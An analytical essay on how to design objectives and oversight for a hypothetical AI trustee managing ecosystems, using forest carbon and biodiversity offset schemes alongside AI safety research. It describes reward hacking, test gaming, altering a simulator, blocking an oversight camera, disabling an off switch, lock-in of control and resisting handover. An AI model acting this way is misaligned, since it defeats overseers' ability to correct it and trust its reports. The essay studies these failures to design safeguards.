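AI researchers disagree about a similar choice, whether to score an agent on the outcomes it produces or the steps it takes. Scoring outcomes lets an agent find methods that nobody has thought of, but it also allows harmful methods. For example, a trustee scored on the number of salmon passing a counter could block a side channel to force more of them past it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that for a sufficiently capable agent, almost any fixed objective based on outcomes leads to disaster. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs a power grid and is scored on outages and simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could forbid either trick once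 they had seen it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

Their main theorem puts a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain. In the simplest case, every outcome is either acceptable or unacceptable, and

bits needed ≥ (1 ÷ attainability) × bits per outcome

Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome. Designers don't know beforehand which outcomes are attainable, so they must describe enough acceptable ones to be fairly sure that the agent can reach at least one. Each outcome takes more bits to describe as acceptable outcomes get rarer.

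The answer depends heavily on the numbers assumed. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are acceptable, the designers want an acceptable result 90% of the time, and attainability is one in a million. The formula then gives 5.5 bits per outcome and 5.5 million bits in all, or about 0.7 megabytes, which is less than many phone photos. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, specifying one acceptable future might take terabytes, and that designers might need millions or billions of them.

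Much then depends on how far a judgement about one outcome carries over to others. The main theorem assumes it doesn't carry over at all. A second version assumes it carries over perfectly within a group of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Language models have learned a lot about what people value, and some of that knowledge probably extends to situations nobody described. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a short list of ecological targets, but it doesn't prove that every trustee scored on outcomes would lead to catastrophe.

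In this model, an agent that acts at random or does nothing is safe, because causing a disaster takes skill. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with an imperfect objective can produce better results than an uninformed agent if designers limit how hard it optimizes that objective. The limit is a penalty for departing from a safe starting policy. The proof shows that a suitable limit exists under certain conditions, but doesn't specify what it is. The results also apply to an objective fixed in advance, and the researchers suggest that continual correction by people might reduce the danger.

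### Approval of each step

The alternative is to score actions directly, for instance by training an AI system to imitate what people do. This makes a strange and harmful plan less likely, but it also limits the system to what its overseers understand. That is a problem because they need a capable trustee more when they don't know how to restore the river themselves.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a compromise called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets some of the credit for later rewards, so an agent can learn to set up a trick in its first step and collect the reward in its fifth. MONA keeps the agent from learning from the results of longer plans by using only that step's reward to train it at each step. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is likely to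 be in future.

The researchers tested MONA in three small settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its reward depended on passing its own tests, so ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. MONA did not. In another, a model summarised loan applications before deciding on them. Ordinary training led it to hide information about the applicants in its summaries and use it to exploit a bias in the reward. MONA prevented this too.

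The third setting is the closest to conservation. An agent in a simple grid world earned points for pushing boxes into a hole, and a camera was supposed to stop it after the first box. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in the others. MONA prevented this, and the overseer did not have to recognise the trick, because blocking the camera earned the agent no reward from the boxes it could push in later.

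Allowing forest loss before a baseline period ends is the same kind of trick. Under MONA, a trustee that proposed delaying its patrols would need an overseer to judge that the delay was good for the forest, and it wouldn't learn from the credits that followed. The method doesn't protect against a single step that deceives the overseer. It also misses good plans whose early steps look pointless to people, and small experiments can't show how much a trustee would lose that way.

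In Australia's regrowth projects, officials approved grazing control because they believed it would bring back forests. An AI trustee trained only on their approval would have kept removing sheep for as long as the officials believed this, however little forest grew back.

### Separate uses for outcomes and actions

An AI trustee should therefore not be rewarded for outcomes in the way that a government is paid for them, but rewarding it for actions alone would repeat Australia's mistake. It would be better to control the trustee through approved actions and use measured outcomes to evaluate those actions. The trustee objective could be to propose actions and carry out those that its overseers expect to do the most good, based only on what they know at the time. Later results would never enter the trustee's score, but an outside body would use them to decide which actions the overseers should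 keep approving.

This works only if the overseers write down what they expect. Suppose they approve grazing control and forecast 6 percentage points of extra canopy in ten years. From 80 suitable properties with willing owners, they choose 40 by lot, and the trustee removes livestock from those. Rain falls on both groups, so if canopy rises by 6 points in both, grazing control has added nothing and the approval should lapse. Evaluators usually have to search for matched land after a scheme has begun, but an AI trustee's overseers could arrange a fair comparison from the start.

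An agency can still make outcomes a target by accident. If it ran 50 versions of a trustee and kept the five with the best forest figures, it would tend to keep any version that had found a way to distort those figures. Poor results and surprisingly good ones should both prompt an investigation, but neither should automatically decide which trustee the agency keeps.

Approval is a proxy too, and a capable optimizer would try to raise it. It could write persuasive proposals or learn which overseers rarely ask questions. It could also divide a harmful plan into pieces that each look harmless, such as 30 small water diversions that together dry out a marsh. MONA removes the reward for completing such a plan, but an overseer who judges each diversion separately could still approve all 30. Overseers should see the running total of similar actions beside every new proposal and make their own forecast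 before they read the trustee's.

The main drawback is that the trustee can't act on ideas its overseers don't understand. Small trials would allow it to use some of them. Overseers could let it test an unfamiliar method on 2 sites out of 200, provided the effects were reversible, and approve wider use only after an outside body had measured the results. In a slow-growing forest, those results might take ten years. A trustee scored on outcomes could start on all 200 sites at once, and if its method was harmful, the overseers might not find out until it had damaged every site.

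## Making gains last: California's forest credit reserve

Even a fair trial can show only that a gain appeared, not that it will last. A forest can burn after ten years of good growth. California requires the carbon behind its forest credits to stay stored for 100 years, four times the term many Australian landholders accept. Since nobody can guarantee that a forest won't burn, the state also runs a shared buffer pool to cover losses. Fires are depleting the pool much faster than its designers expected.

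### Who pays when the carbon escapes

California caps greenhouse gas emissions and lets polluters cover part of their obligation with offsets, many of them from forests in other states. Each time a forest project earns credits, it contributes between 8% and 20% of them to the reserve pool, with riskier projects contributing more, according to *Permanence Risks to Biodiversity and Nature-Based Carbon Offsets* (Dhond, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2026).

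A loss of credited carbon is called a reversal, and its cause determines who must make up for it. If wildfire, disease or a catastrophic storm kills the trees, the regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), cancels credits from the pool to match the loss, and the polluters who bought the project's credits keep them. If the owner causes the reversal, for instance by felling too much timber, the owner must replace the credits. CARB's *Appendix 5*, a set of replies to comments on its 2026 rule changes, adds that ordinary tree deaths don't count as reversals because growth models already include them.

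CARB defines "owner" broadly enough to include a land trust that holds only a conservation easement, which restricts what the landowner may do. Land trusts complained that they might have to pay for felling they had no power to prevent. CARB left the parties to divide the liability by contract.

### Fire losses so far

The pool held 27,921,063 credits on July 2, 2026, according to CARB's *Linked California and Québec Cap-and-Invest Programs Compliance Instrument Report* (2026). That is about 12% of the forest credits in the state's accounts.

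In November 2023, the nonprofit CarbonPlan (2023) put wildfire losses at nearly 11 million credits. Projects had contributed a total of 33.5 million credits to the reserve, and CarbonPlan estimated that only 6.6 million of these were meant to cover a century of wildfire losses. One project, Colville in eastern Washington, had reported losses of more than 5.5 million tonnes.

Colville was burning again in July 2026. Badgley (2026), in *The 2026 fire season has officially begun for California forest offset projects*, reported that another fire had burned more than half of the Opal Mountain project in Oregon. He expected the pool to lose over 500,000 credits, roughly 2% of its balance, to Opal Mountain and at least as many to Colville.

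The official balance lags behind fire losses because operators have two years after reporting a possible reversal to estimate its size. Dhond and colleagues cite a warning that one outbreak of a disease such as sudden oak death could exhaust the credits reserved for biological risks, but they don't report that this has happened.

### How big the reserve would need to be

Suppose a forest has a 0.5% chance each year of losing any given tonne of its credited carbon. Ignoring regrowth, the expected share left after a century is

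(1 − 0.005)^100 = 61%

The other 39% has been lost. If the owner put 15 of every 100 credits into the pool and sold 85, only 61 tonnes now back the 85 credits sold. The pool would have run out in year 33. A 15% pool lasts the full century only if annual losses are no more than about 0.16%.

New projects can hide such a shortfall for a long time, because each one adds credits to the pool immediately but brings a hundred years of risk that the pool must cover. Sharing risk also helps less than it does with house fires, because a drought can dry out forests across several states in the same summer.

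More detailed estimates point the same way. Badgley, Chay and colleagues (2022) assessed the pool as an insurer would and reached the conclusion in their title, *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*. In May 2026, *Nature* published century-long projections of fire, drought and pests by a team led by Wu Chao of Tsinghua University. The university reports that 116 California projects would need a pool of about 82.4 million tonnes, roughly six times what they have. The estimate ranged from 2.2 to 8 times the current pool, depending on assumptions about climate, regrowth and salvage logging.

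### Protecting the balance instead of the carbon

A reserve that is too small gives its administrators a reason to recognise fewer losses. In April 2026, CARB's *Notice of Public Availability of Modified Text* (2026) changed what counts as a "conservative" estimate after a reversal. The California Forest Carbon Coalition (2026) quotes the draft as requiring estimates to "err on the side of overestimating actual onsite carbon stocks", so that uncertainty doesn't deplete the reserve.

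If surveyors think that between 40 and 60 of a forest's 100 credited tonnes survived a fire, using the midpoint would cancel 50 credits, while using the high estimate would cancel 40. The high estimate makes the pool look better by ten credits without changing how much carbon dioxide is in the atmosphere. The coalition, which speaks for forest projects, called the difference "unrecognized atmospheric harm". Its members would rather the pool covered the loss than cover it themselves, but its arithmetic is right. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because the draft rule protected the pool's balance, which was supposed to indicate whether California could honour its guarantee.

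Gradual losses raise a similar problem. VERA, an association of offset developers, objected that the proposed rules would make it practically impossible to have the pool cover trees killed by pests and diseases over many years. CARB replied that developers can use dated satellite images to show when a reversal happened, and don't need a full survey every year. It also confirmed that developers can't combine losses from several years when each year's loss was too small to count.

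The pool can also attract risky forests. In November 2024, CarbonPlan (2024) reported that the owners of Klamath East, a project that had ended after an unintentional loss, wanted to enrol the same forest again. The rules allow this, and it isn't double counting, because the pool's credits replaced the lost ones. But CarbonPlan warned that readmitting risky forests would probably drain the pool faster.

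### Managing durability

Dhond and colleagues reviewed 137 studies of what stops offsets from lasting. Physical hazards such as fire and flooding appeared in 34% of them, and faulty design or measurement in 31%. Problems with governance, data, money, politics or local communities appeared in 77%. The most common single problem was limited access to data, followed by developers failing to do what they had promised.

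These percentages count how often researchers raised a problem, so they aren't failure rates. Some of the studies were legal or conceptual papers, which are likely to focus on governance. Fire was the most often reported risk in studies published since 2020. Still, weak governance can make a physical loss last. In Michigan's wetland programme, staff shortages and a cumbersome process for referring violations meant that offenders rarely faced penalties and damaged sites weren't repaired.

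Dhond and colleagues therefore want schemes to manage durability, which they define as the capacity to sustain additional ecological benefits over time. A scheme would define failure in advance and monitor for as long as the gain is supposed to last. It would also make somebody liable, reduce hazards through work such as planned burning, and secure funding for all of this. Setting a fixed term doesn't settle any of these matters. For example, California takes 9% of credits to cover bankruptcy and similar failures but doesn't check whether the owners are creditworthy.

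The weakness of the proposal by Dhond and colleagues is that it relies on institutions, which can also fail. A court can enforce a 100-year promise more easily than a promise of good management, and a new government can close the managing agency. Dhond and colleagues acknowledge this danger. A long fixed term seems worth keeping as a minimum, with management added.

They also point out that schemes measure additionality against a baseline, but usually check permanence only by how much carbon is on the site. A forest could keep all its carbon and still lose its credited gain if unprotected forests nearby recovered to the same level. Schemes would notice this only if they kept updating the baseline after issuing the credits.

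### Wetland credits sold before the wetland is proven

American wetland banks must protect their sites forever, put legal restrictions on the land and fund its care. Regulators release credits in stages as a site meets ecological targets. But banks are only required to monitor a site for five years, so they can sell credits before anyone knows whether the wetland will last.

A hypothetical bank expects to earn 100 credits and has sold 80 by year three. Its plants look healthy when monitoring ends in year five, and it sells the remaining 20. In year eight, an invasive reed takes over. The developers who bought the credits have already filled in their own wetlands, and the regulator has no credits left to withhold. The money set aside for care might pay for removing the reed if someone is still checking the site.

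Dhond and colleagues describe a similar pattern in restored streams. In several offset projects, the number of fish species fell back to its earlier level within seven years, so a five-year check could have missed the failure.

Releasing credits early makes practical sense because building a wetland costs money at the start, and few investors would wait 30 years for their first sale. Some carbon researchers propose issuing credits only for gains already observed, then reducing them to account for carbon the forest will probably release later. Dhond and colleagues think this approach suits biodiversity less well because it needs good data and credible forecasts.

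### Scoring a trustee only for gains that last

An AI trustee has no investors to repay, so its overseers could wait to see whether restored land lasts before giving full credit for it. Under the trustee objective, each restored hectare might earn a thirtieth of a point for every year it stays in good condition. A wetland that failed after eight years would have earned 27% of its possible score, whereas the bank in the example had already sold all its credits.

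This rule removes the reward for quick, fragile work, but it could lead a trustee to favour places that barely change. An upland forest is a safer source of points than a river delta, where floods move the banks, even if the delta needs more help.

The other problem is that a trustee that can earn points for 30 years has a reason to care about who runs the site in year 29, who measures it and whether anyone might replace the trustee before then. MONA is meant to avoid this kind of incentive. It would be safer to delay payment to the company that operates the trustee. The company could receive its fee in 30 instalments, each depending on an outside survey, while the trustee's score still depended on its overseers' approval of each step. The company would then have a reason to influence the surveys, but courts and auditors have more experience with companies than with AI trustees.

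### Penalising irreversible change

The other way to write permanence into an objective is to make the trustee avoid irreversible damage. Designers can't list every kind, but *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a method that doesn't need a list. Attainable utility preservation measures how far an action would change the agent's ability to pursue other goals.

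1. Designers give the agent its main goal and a set of other goals, which can be random.
2. The agent learns how well it could do on each of the other goals if it started pursuing that goal now.
3. Before acting, it estimates how much the action would change each of these figures, compared with doing nothing at that moment.
4. It adds up the changes, counting increases as well as decreases, and subtracts a penalty from the action's reward.

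adjusted reward = reward − λ × (total change ÷ total ability if it does nothing)

The designers choose λ, which sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose a river trustee could score 10 on helping salmon, 8 on helping marsh birds and 6 on supplying farms with water, for a total of 24. It can dig a fish channel through the marsh, which earns a reward of 1 but changes these scores by 1, 7 and 2. Or it can open an existing gate each spring, which earns a reward of 0.7 and changes them by 1, 1 and 0.

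channel: 1 − λ × 10/24

gate: 0.7 − λ × 2/24

With λ at 1, the gate scores 0.62 and the channel 0.58, so the marsh survives. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the channel scores higher, at 0.72 to the gate's 0.64. The method penalizes irreversible damage, but a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty.

Random goals are useful because different goals often depend on the same things. Breaking a machine interferes with making anything it could produce, including what the designers really wanted. In one of the experiments, five random goals were enough to prevent a harmful side effect.

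Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, each with a different trap. An ordinary agent avoided two. The full version of the method, which used an accurate model to plan nine steps ahead, avoided all five. Changing one part of the design produced failures that would be serious for a trustee.

| What the penalty measures | What the agent did | A trustee's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
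| Change from the starting state | Blocked a moving pallet that was not in its way | Stops floods and fires that the ecosystem needs |
| Change from a world where it never acted | Saved a vase, took the reward, then put the vase back where it would break | Restores a marsh, collects the score and lets it dry out |
| Only decreases in its abilities | Disabled its off switch | Resists an order to hand over the river |
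| Any change, compared with doing nothing at each step | Avoided all five traps | Leaves a spreading weed alone |

The last row shows a drawback of the successful version, which never penalizes doing nothing. That makes sense for a factory robot, but a trustee may have been appointed because the river was already declining. The penalty also discourages large improvements, such as removing a dam, because they would change almost everything the trustee could do.

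Another limitation is how far ahead the method must predict. A simpler version compared outcomes only one step ahead and failed the off-switch test because the consequences came later. Nine steps were enough in a grid world, but a trustee might need to predict how a drainage ditch will affect a marsh over 40 years. A trustee that computed its own penalty could reduce it by predicting little change, so an outside body should make the forecast.

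In 2020, Turner and two other researchers applied the method to SafeLife, a set of larger artificial worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. One randomly generated goal was enough to reduce side effects. SafeLife has living patterns that an agent can disturb, but its rules are known exactly, unlike those of a river.

### The lock-in problem

An instruction to make gains permanent gives a capable optimizer a reason to make its own control permanent too. It might sign century-long land contracts that name it as manager, or keep monitoring records in a form that only it can use. Either step could look like prudent stewardship. Nobody has observed an AI trustee doing this, but the agent that disabled its off switch did so because it couldn't earn its reward once shut down.

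People may have good reasons to undo a gain. A court might return a restored marsh to a tribe that wants to manage it differently, or new research might show that the planted trees were the wrong species. A trustee whose score depended on the marsh staying as it was would have a reason to delay the handover or lobby against it. Any human power to reverse the trustee's decisions would threaten its score.

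Dhond and colleagues cite research on California forest projects in which the incentive to maximise carbon discouraged thinning and planned burning, which raised the risk of a larger fire. Mason (2026) makes the same criticism in slides for a Climate Center webinar, arguing that managing land only for carbon makes it less resilient to fire.

Suppose planned burning removes 0.5% of a forest's carbon each year. Without it, the forest loses nothing for 19 years, and then a fire removes 40% in year 20. At the end of year 19, the forest without planned burning has 100% of its carbon and the forest with it has 91%. A year later, they have 60% and 90%. A trustee judged at any time in the first 19 years would do better by putting out every fire.

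Attainable utility preservation handles some of this well. It penalises seizing new powers, and in the grid world it made the agent accept being shut down. It works less well for fire, because someone has to decide what "doing nothing" means. If the trustee already runs the fire crews, doing nothing could mean that the crews keep putting out fires or that they stay at home. The penalty would favour whichever default the designers had chosen.

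### Repairing losses or preventing change

A duty to repair losses seems better for most ecosystems than a duty to prevent change. Ecologists would set a normal range of change for the forest, perhaps 2% to 5% of it burning each year. The trustee would face no consequences for change within that range. If losses went beyond it, the trustee would have to report them promptly and propose repairs, which an outside body would pay for from a reserve. The trustee would need human approval for any commitment lasting more than a few years.

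Repair must not earn points, or the trustee could benefit from letting damage happen and then fixing it. The trustee would also have a reason to blame the weather for its own mistakes, as a California owner has a reason to call a reversal unintentional, so the outside body should decide the cause. If matched forests burned just as badly, the trustee probably wasn't at fault, but the reserve should still cover the lost gain.

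Some losses, such as the death of a thousand-year-old tree or the extinction of a species, cannot be repaired. A duty to prevent them should therefore remain, enforced as a prohibition rather than a penalty that a high enough score could outweigh.

The reserve would also need to be larger than the record of individual forests suggests, because copies of one AI system can make the same mistake everywhere. Suppose 50 forests each face a 2% chance that their trustee chooses a disastrous planting plan. If the trustees fail independently, one forest would fail on average, and a reserve able to restore four would nearly always be enough. If all 50 trustees are copies of one model, the average is still one, but there is a 2% chance of losing all 50 forests at once.

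## Like-for-like and irreplaceability rules: offsets in New South Wales

A reserve can make up for a lost tonne of carbon because any other tonne will do, but species aren't interchangeable. No number of koalas can replace the last colony of a frog species. A like-for-like rule therefore allows a loss to be offset only by a gain of the same kind, and an irreplaceability rule doesn't allow it to be offset at all. The Australian state of New South Wales has had both rules since 2017, but their exceptions allow a good deal of damage.

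### How the scheme matches losses to gains

A developer who wants to clear native vegetation in New South Wales must first avoid and reduce the damage where possible. An accredited assessor, usually an ecological consultant, then works out the number and kind of credits the developer needs for the remaining damage. The credits come from landholders who agree to manage their land for nature permanently. Landholders can sell the credits immediately, although the gains the credits represent are expected to take about 20 years to appear.

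The Audit Office of NSW's 2022 report *Effectiveness of the Biodiversity Offsets Scheme* counts 867 kinds of species credit and 1,394 kinds of ecosystem credit. A developer who harms a threatened species must buy credits for the same species, but these can come from anywhere in the state. Replacement vegetation must be close to the damaged site, and a threatened ecological community must be offset with the same community. If the cleared trees had hollows, where many animals nest, the replacement trees must have hollows too.

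A developer who can't find the right credits, or chooses not to look for them, can pay into a government fund. The obligation then passes to a public body, the Biodiversity Conservation Trust, and building can begin. The Trust cannot refuse a developer who accepts its quoted price. It must look for matching credits, but if it finds none, "variation rules" allow it to buy credits of another kind. It can also pay for a conservation action, which is work meant to help the species without buying credits. The Trust says it looks for a match for at least two years before doing either.

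### A surplus of the wrong credits

By February 2022, assessors had estimated that proposed developments could need about 1.7 million species credits. Landholders' proposed sites could produce almost 1.8 million, but 1.6 million of those were for one species. Despite the small overall surplus, the sites could meet only 16% of the demand for animal credits and 1% of the demand for plant credits.

The New South Wales figures are the best argument for a like-for-like rule, but they also show why one is hard to run. The Audit Office of NSW found that 97% of species credit types had never been traded. About 340 developers had paid the fund a total of about $90 million, while fewer than 27 had met their obligations by buying credits created under the scheme. The fund's price calculator relied on past sales, and there were too few to keep it up to date. As a result, it reportedly set prices too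 low, which made the fund more attractive to developers and left landholders with fewer buyers. The Trust had met about 20% of the obligations it had taken on, and had met all of those like for like.

That last achievement did not continue as the Trust worked to clear the backlog. IPART's *Biodiversity Credits Market Monitoring* (2026), the last of three annual reviews by the state's pricing tribunal, reports that in 2024–25 the Trust for the first time bought more credits than it took on, but 35% of that year's purchases were not like for like. By June 2025, the Trust had at least partly relaxed the rule for 40% of the 326 kinds of credit that developers had passed to it, a share that rose to 56% nine months later.

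The Illawarra zieria, an endangered shrub that grows in only one region, has fared worst. The Trust plans to meet obligations for nearly 3,000 zieria credits through conservation actions, because no landholder has ever created one. Most of the demand came suddenly, from clearing by one large developer.

By mid-2025, landholders had also committed 171 sites covering about 93,000 hectares to conservation under the scheme. IPART thinks that much of this conservation might not have happened otherwise. It adds that some sellers offered land they had no other use for, so not all of the area is additional conservation.

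### Charging more for rare species

The Trust adds a 12.3% risk premium to its price for every species credit, however rare the species. IPART wants the premium to reflect the chance that no match exists. Developers would then pay more to damage something scarce, and landholders who had it could charge more.

IPART's main example is the glossy black-cockatoo. The Trust expects to meet about 60% of its 1,100 credits for this bird through conservation actions, even though landholders offered cockatoo credits at four government auctions and sold none. IPART blames the fund's price, which acts as a ceiling because no developer will pay more than the fund charges. The agency running the auctions says it didn't pass the credits to the Trust because none of the offers met its price criteria. But the ceiling doesn't fully explain the failed sales, because the most recent offer was 10% below the fund's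 price.

A higher price might still persuade someone in the Illawarra to look for zieria on their land, but it can't help if there is none left to protect. The Environmental Defenders Office, a legal charity, suggested letting the environment minister bar developers from paying into the fund for such species. IPART accepts that price alone may not stop developers from using the fund for them. But it prefers to warn the officials who approve projects, because some projects may be important enough to go ahead anyway. The NSW Minerals Council objects to higher charges because the law already allows substitutes, which reduce the risk that the fund can't meet its obligations. This is true of the fund's finances, but substitutes don't help zieria.

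In 2023, a statutory review of the scheme's founding law, led by the former Treasury head Ken Henry, found similar problems with the market. The government responded with a plan and, in August 2024, a reform bill, according to Mondaq's *NSW plans for nature with net positive biodiversity offset reforms*. The resulting law, which took effect in March 2025, commits the scheme to an eventual net gain for nature and allows regulations to restrict payments into the fund. It also gives the Trust three years to meet each obligation. If the Trust fails to do so in time, it must agree a solution with the minister.

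The deadline addresses the backlog but makes the matching rule harder to follow. IPART expects the Trust to use more substitutes, because the Trust still can't refuse obligations it is unlikely to match. Draft regulations from June 2026 would make developers search the market before paying into the fund, but only if they need at least 100 credits of one kind, and most developers who use the fund need fewer.

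### The international record

New South Wales is not unusual. *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under “no net loss” policies* (zu Ermgassen, Baker and colleagues, 2019) describes a search of 15,715 articles for evidence on policies that promise gains at least as large as the losses. Only 32 studies reported ecological outcomes. They found success in about a third of the policies and individual offsets, mainly in wetlands. None of the four forest studies found success, although two-thirds of the world's offsets are in forested ecosystems.

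A third may be an overestimate, because most of the studies measured area, which is a poor guide to the species living there. The studies also covered only about 2% of the known area of offsets, in five countries. Researchers most often attributed success to a high multiplier, meaning the offset was much larger than the damaged site.

The review found no evidence of success for offsets that protect existing habitat instead of restoring it. The gain from such an offset is the damage it prevents, so protecting a woodland that has a 50% chance of being cleared appears to gain half the woodland's value. But Maron, von Hase and colleagues point out in *Biodiversity offsets, their effectiveness, and their role in a Nature-Positive future* (2025) that the gain is zero if the law would have made whoever cleared it provide an offset anyway. However, they cite one large mine in Madagascar that is on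 track to balance its forest losses by protecting other forest, because deforestation nearby was so fast that protection made a real difference. Nobody could tell whether the mine had also balanced its losses of rare plants and animals.

Maron and colleagues, who include the lead author of the 2019 review, argue that offsets look worse than other conservation measures partly because their targets are so explicit. National parks don't have to save a stated amount of habitat. Few people would call the protected areas in Costa Rica and Queensland failures, although evaluations found that they had prevented deforestation on only about 10% of their land over three decades or more.

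That is a fair point about the comparison, but it doesn't excuse the shortfall. A disappointing offset is worse than the missed opportunity of a disappointing park, because officials have already allowed damage in exchange for the offset, and they might have refused if they had known how little it would achieve.

### Losses that no credit can cover

New South Wales officials must also decide whether a project would have "serious and irreversible" impacts on the species and ecological communities at the greatest risk of extinction. They consider whether the species or community is declining rapidly, has a very small population, occupies a very limited area or is unlikely to recover even if people improve its habitat.

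Officials must refuse an ordinary development that would have serious and irreversible impacts on biodiversity. They may still approve a project that the government classes as State significant, but they must first consider those impacts and whether further measures are needed. The Audit Office of NSW found that these major projects and infrastructure accounted for over 90% of assessed offset obligations. The prohibition therefore does not apply to the projects that cause most of the damage. After approval, the developer can pay into the Biodiversity Conservation Fund even for an irreversible impact.

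English regulations list irreplaceable habitats, including ancient woodland, blanket bog and limestone pavement. Developers can't offset the loss of these habitats through the scoring formula used for others. Under national planning policy, councils should refuse projects that would cause such a loss unless there are wholly exceptional reasons and a suitable compensation plan. A list like this is easier to apply than the New South Wales test because nobody has to estimate an extinction risk. However, a list of habitats can miss a very rare species that lives in an ordinary one.

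The European Union's taxonomy, which defines which investments count as environmentally sustainable, excludes conservation work done to offset another activity's damage. This is weaker than a prohibition because it only withholds a label and leaves the damage legal.

### Why a weight cannot protect a unique site

An AI trustee's designers could weight habitats by importance, so that losing a rare habitat lowers the trustee's score more than losing a common one. Suppose a trustee manages a valley with one 2-hectare fen, home to a snail found nowhere else. The trustee earns a point for each hectare of new woodland and loses 50 points for each hectare of fen it destroys.

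score = woodland gained − 50 × fen lost

| Plan | Woodland gained (ha) | Fen lost (ha) | Score | Permitted if destroying the fen is prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant around the fen | 70 | 0 | 70 | Yes |
| Divert its spring to nearby fields | 120 | 2 | 20 | No |
| Divert its spring across the valley | 250 | 2 | 150 | No |

Designers who had thought only of the first two plans would consider the fen safe. A capable optimizer finds the third plan and drains it. The designers could raise the weight to 100, which cuts the third plan's score to 50, but a plan that created 300 hectares of woodland would then score 100 and win. The fen survives only if

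weight × fen lost > extra woodland gained by destroying it

The right-hand side grows as the trustee gets better at finding plans, so no fixed weight is permanently safe. Under a prohibition, the trustee instead discards every plan that destroys the fen and then picks the best of the rest.

In this example, the prohibition means giving up 180 hectares of woodland. An economist might reasonably ask whether one snail is worth that much. The main reply is that people can plant woodland later or in another valley, but they can't bring back the snail. Maron and colleagues raise a similar concern that replacing offsets with a simple tax on damage could exchange irreplaceable ecosystems for easily replaceable ones.

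Prohibitions would be too strict for common habitats. For example, removing a weir to let fish through may drain a pond upstream, and a trustee should sometimes be allowed to do this. For these habitats, the trustee's objective could include a separate account for each kind, so that gains in one could not offset losses in another. The trustee could drain the pond only once a similar pond existed nearby and an outside body had checked it. If the trustee finds no match, it should leave the pond alone. In New South Wales, by contrast, the damage usually comes first, which leaves the Trust choosing between a poor substitute and none.

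The New South Wales market clearly shows a drawback of separate accounts. If the designers distinguish more kinds of habitat, each is better protected, but the trustee will find a match less often. Separate accounts also don't stop a trustee from putting all its effort into whichever habitat is easiest to expand.

A written prohibition won't always stop an AI system either. GPT-6 Astra occasionally broke even an explicit restriction in testing, and a single breach could destroy a unique site. Designers should also keep the means of destruction out of the trustee's reach, for example by having a person hold the key to a gate that must be opened to divert the spring.

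### Reclassifying the site

The easiest way around a like-for-like rule is to change which type a habitat counts as. A trustee that draws the habitat map could record a damaged fen as wet grassland, or let a fen dry out until that label was accurate.

An outside body should therefore map and classify the land before the trustee starts work, considering both what each site could support and its present condition. Only that body should be able to change the map, and never while the trustee has a related proposal pending. It needs to review the map regularly, because the map will contain mistakes and become outdated as the climate changes. The trustee may report errors, but overseers should be suspicious if its corrections nearly always make a site easier to develop.

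Broad categories create a less obvious loophole. New South Wales sorts its 1,394 kinds of ecosystem credit into 364 trading groups, an average of nearly four kinds per group. A trustee using similar groups could match every loss with a gain in the same group and still lose the rarest kind in each, if that kind happened to grow on the most useful land. The outside body can prevent this by giving the rarest kinds their own accounts.

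### Choosing not to look

A protected species can't block a plan if nobody knows it is there. In New South Wales, developers can assume that a species is present and buy credits for it without surveying the site. An ecological assessor told IPART that this can cost less than the survey, which gives developers a reason not to look. Assuming that the species is present errs on the side of requiring more credits, but officials may never learn that they have approved the destruction of an important population.

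An AI trustee should face a stronger presumption. Its objective would treat any site without an adequate survey as irreplaceable, so the trustee would have to survey the site before it could act. This fits Maron and colleagues' view that developers should avoid harming a rare species, rather than rely on an offset, when nobody knows how to conserve it effectively.

The presumption gives the trustee a new incentive to survey badly. For example, it could search for a frog in the dry season or at noon. Even an honest survey can miss an animal. If each visit has a 60% chance of detecting a frog that is present, a single visit will miss it 40% of the time, while three independent visits will all miss it about 6% of the time. The outside body should therefore choose the method, the dates and the number of visits.

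A capable trustee might also infer from sound recordings and soil maps, collected for other purposes, that a frog was probably present, even if no one had surveyed for it. A rule that covered only confirmed sightings would let the trustee withhold that inference. Overseers could require it to publish its estimates for rare species before it proposes any work. They could also give the same data to a copy of the trustee that has no project to promote, and compare the two sets of estimates.

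The presumption should cover only actions that people couldn't reverse within a few years, such as draining, clearing or flooding a site. Most land has never had a thorough survey, and a trustee shouldn't need one for minor work such as weeding.

### Acting before the listing

People usually get advance warning of new protections, which gives them time to clear land before the rules take effect. Landowners may have done this before some jurisdictional forest schemes began. An AI trustee could read the same ecological papers as the officials who list species, and might predict a listing years ahead. It could then do its most destructive work before the listing and truthfully report that it had broken no rule.

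Protection should therefore start when somebody nominates a species or site, before officials make a final decision. In New South Wales, anyone with suitable information can nominate a species for the list of those most at risk. But if every nomination stopped work immediately, an opponent could halt a river restoration by nominating many local species. To limit this, temporary protection could lapse after six months unless independent scientists found a credible case for listing. Species and sites would still be unprotected in the years before a nomination, so the trustee should also have to disclose any listing it expects.

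### When a prohibition blocks everything

Almost any action carries some chance of harming something irreplaceable. If the trustee objective forbids every plan with any such risk, the trustee can't repair a footbridge. Doing nothing may be risky too, because the fen might already be drying out.

Designers could instead allow any action with less than a 0.1% chance of destroying the fen. That seems strict, but if a trustee takes 1,000 such actions and the risks are independent, the chance that the fen survives them all is

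(1 − 0.001)^1,000 = 37%

A better rule would limit the total risk from all the trustee's actions, for example to 1% over ten years. The trustee would have to choose which work was worth using part of that allowance, and it could not take more risk by splitting a dangerous project into small pieces. A body independent of the trustee should estimate the risks.

Some actions, such as blocking a ditch that drains the fen, would lower the total risk. The trustee should be free to propose these even when it has used up its allowance. But it must not earn extra allowance for them, because it could then gain by exaggerating the danger of doing nothing, much as forest developers exaggerated their baselines.

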